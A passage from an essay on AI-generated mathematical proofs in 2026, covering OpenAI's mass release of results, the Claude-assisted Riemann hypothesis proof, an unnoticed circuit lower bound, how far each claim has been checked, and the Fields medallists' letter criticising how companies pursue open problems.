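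OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families amount to about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Neither 9% nor 6% is quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. It has also not said which problems the model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, 2026), so nobody outside the company can study what those problems have in common.

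Published counts of the Lean proofs differ. Hindustan Times gives 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, which agrees with Quanta Magazine's "about a third". Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, give 42%, or about 156 problems, as does Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean proofs, so the count probably rose from 127 on the first day to about 156 a few days later. By either count, most of the results lacked a complete formal proof.

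According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts on 7 October because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 of the remaining 719, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

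One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter have real part ½. The model's paper proves that none of them has a real part above ⅞, so a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^⅞. Riemann's conjecture would reduce this limit to roughly *x*^½. For *x* = 10¹⁶, that would lower it from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸. The result has a Lean proof, which an outsider has replicated. Its formal statement is only nine lines long, so there is little room for a mistake about what it proves.

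### Later claims and how far people have checked them

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One concerns the Kakeya conjecture, which is that a set containing a thin needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Mathematicians had already proved this for up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number.

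The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a standard kind of logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, even the best method takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. Computer scientists had based many other claims about hard problems on the hypothesis.

The third is about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. Another Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory makes mathematical sense and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, but it has withheld the 1,147-page argument. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

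On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day, after two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also says he has proved.

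| Result, all from 2026 | Latest reported state of checking |
|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture is false | Mathematicians verified, rewrote and improved the proof |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof, which differs from the paper |
| No zeta zeros with real part above ⅞ | Lean proof, replicated by an outsider |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | Proof public, experts still studying it in late October |
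| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Proof public, experts still studying it in late October |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | Proof withheld in late October |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof, certified by two organisations |

### Who took each step in mathematics

In nearly all these cases, people chose the question and set the standard of success, which was a valid proof or disproof, and the machine found the answer. Recognising why the answer mattered was easier than usual, because mathematicians had spent decades working out what would follow from these conjectures. Many theorems, for example, assume a general form of the Riemann hypothesis.

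OpenAI's prompt gave the model little choice about its goal. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), OpenAI instructed the model to settle each problem completely, even if nobody had solved it before. The model still had to choose its methods. Its proof about the zeta function, for example, combines two existing methods of comparison. Game-playing systems also learned this kind of judgement about means.

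Some of the answers are breakthroughs by the usual standards of the field. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said the result about the zeta function would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The unit-distance result is less famous but a clearer case, because mathematicians have already built on it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Bloom, who had thought about that problem a good deal, was surprised. He said people are willing to try harder once they know something might be possible.

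The model's answer to Erdős's problem is a more direct counterexample to the first premise than Karl Jansky's faint hiss, because the discoverer is a machine. The model did not choose the problem, yet its answer changed what mathematicians could do next. AI systems can therefore make breakthroughs on questions that people have posed, unless a breakthrough has to overturn a field's basic ideas. Thomas Wolf did require something like that, and these results give him no obvious reason to change his mind.

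Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it depends on structures that people built. That is a fair way to assign credit, but human mathematicians depend on the same structures, and for 167 years none of them had used them to prove the hypothesis.

The Riemann proof is also the result in the table with the best-documented human choices. In Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge says he had been planning for the problem since his student days. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and steered the work towards a setting where a proof like it might succeed. Accounts of his note differ about the crucial step, a long chain of mathematical transformations. Freedom Bunker credits the chain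 to Claude, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits it to Alpöge and says Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

The most famous proof of the year is therefore weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone than the October results are, if OpenAI has accurately described how it got them. On either account, a specialist with a long-standing interest chose the problem and the general approach. But the machine supplied steps that he could not fully explain, so it did more than carry out his instructions.

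Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, expects this division of labour to spread. According to Willison (2026), he described in June a future of large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. The economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, makes a similar distinction but expects it to be temporary. He says nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, but that someone probably will soon.

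### The claim that a model finds related problems

A stronger claim about choosing problems began to circulate in October. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an essay about an OpenAI model called "Bel" internally. According to the essay, OpenAI was going to say that Bel showed signs of research taste. Given one problem from a mathematician's area, Bel could reportedly find all the related problems in that person's research programme by itself and solve them.

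Someone outside OpenAI predicted that the company would say this, and OpenAI does not appear to have published such a demonstration. The October release makes the idea somewhat plausible, because its families include consequences of the main results and some of its papers build on others. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release. But what OpenAI has published does not show whether the model searched for these connections unprompted or because people asked it to.

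Even a successful demonstration would need careful interpretation, because a model that starts from a problem in a mathematician's research programme inherits many of the decisions the mathematician has made over years about what is interesting. It is also easy to list related problems. A more informative test would be to stop the model after it had solved a few of these and have specialists judge the problems it proposes next, mixed with suggestions from people. If the specialists preferred the model's choices, that would be strong evidence against the view that machines cannot choose their own problems.

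### An important theorem that OpenAI did not announce

In the other case, a machine proved something that nobody had asked it to prove. It began with matrix multiplication. The usual method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. Mathematicians call the lowest power of *n* that any method can approach the exponent. It cannot be below 2, because the answer itself contains *n*² numbers. One of OpenAI's October papers lowered the best known upper limit from about 2.37 to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November the company published a paper claiming that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. (The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that it is 2, and the two claims cannot both be right.)

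The November paper reaches this result through an apparently unrelated problem, checking whether a list contains any repeats. A circuit of simple logic gates can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. The paper argues that an exponent below 9/4 would let many such circuits share their work so efficiently that they would use fewer gates than the lower limit for the task, which the paper first has to establish.

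That limit may matter more than the theorem it helps to prove. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the circuit needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, where *n* is the size of the input and *a* is some positive number. If *a* were 0.1 and the logarithm were to base 2, an input of size one million would need at least about 1.35 million gates. That is little more than one gate per item, but the ratio grows with the input. All previous limits for comparable problems on general circuits had grown only in proportion to the input, and computer scientists had been trying to do better since the early 1970s.

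Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed the result while reading the paper, and New Scientist reported it on 4 December. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports their reactions. Zamir thinks it could be more important than everything OpenAI's models had solved before. The result made him somewhat more hopeful that someone will eventually settle whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve, though he still considers this unlikely. Williams called the method a completely new framework, but could not yet explain exactly how it works.

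The result is not yet fully verified. OpenAI's Lean code covers a related type of network, but not the step from those networks to ordinary circuits. Zamir is confident of that step because it needs little extra mathematics. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a Lean proof of the step, but the proof assumes a statement from OpenAI's own code. Nobody had refereed either the paper or the audit when the audit appeared on 5 December.

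If the proof is right, Zamir and Williams were the first people known to have recognised its importance. OpenAI had not presented the limit as a discovery, and Zamir does not know whether anyone there reviewed the paper before publication. He concludes that an AI system can do its task without reporting that it has found something more important.

This is good evidence that a machine can find an answer without recognising its importance, as happened with the detector designs from Mario Krenn's group. But unlike the farmers who dug up the Terracotta Army, the model could describe what it had found. It stated the limit correctly and was able to use it, and the paper's summary mentions the connection. The omission may also have come from the task, since the instructions were to settle the exponent and gave the system no reason to highlight anything else. A simple test would be to give a model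 the finished paper and ask it to name the most important theorem. If it picked the limit on circuits, then the November system lacked an instruction to look, which is much easier to supply than judgement.

People also miss the importance of their own lemmas, but they usually tell colleagues about a proof before publishing it, and a colleague may see what they missed. OpenAI has published hundreds of manuscripts, many over 100 pages long, and Zamir found this one confusing and badly written. The collection may contain other valuable results that nobody has read closely enough to notice.

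### The Fields medallists' letter and the replies

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, which three more medallists and more than 8,000 other people later signed. The letter describes the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians as "severely misaligned". In the extracts that Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reprints, the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that companies using open problems to test their models will shut down lines of inquiry before anyone has drawn new methods or questions from them. They also say that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper account of the ideas or of the earlier work behind them.

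This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole field. For centuries, the number of hard problems that mathematicians solved was a fair measure of how much they had learned, because they could seldom solve one without learning something useful elsewhere. A company that optimises for solved problems can raise the number without anyone learning as much. The letter's signatories say that a standard objective function for mathematics leaves out the purpose of mathematics, which supports part of the second premise. This does not rule out a better function that captures that purpose.

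Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that understanding is the point of mathematics, but replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. People already accept some proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret machine proofs in the same way. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the letter either.

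Events since then give some support to both sides. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his research, but he told the Financial Times that he was not sure anyone understood the proof yet, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). The Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy was delighted that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years and had expected to die without resolving. The unit-distance proof did open a new line of work, but OpenAI published it with help from mathematicians who rewrote the argument and explained its ideas, and the October release was far too large for them to do the same.

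OpenAI has since promised to pay for conferences and workshops on its results, and it consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish them. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that one group of critics, the Association for Human Mathematics, asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI, and that Tao shared its statement.

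Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' letter and belongs to the group that advises OpenAI, says that a problem's real importance lies in the new lines of research it opens and in what its proof reveals about other problems. It is too early to judge most of the October results by that standard. Whether they meet it also depends on mathematicians choosing to spend months reading a machine's proof instead of working on their own problems.
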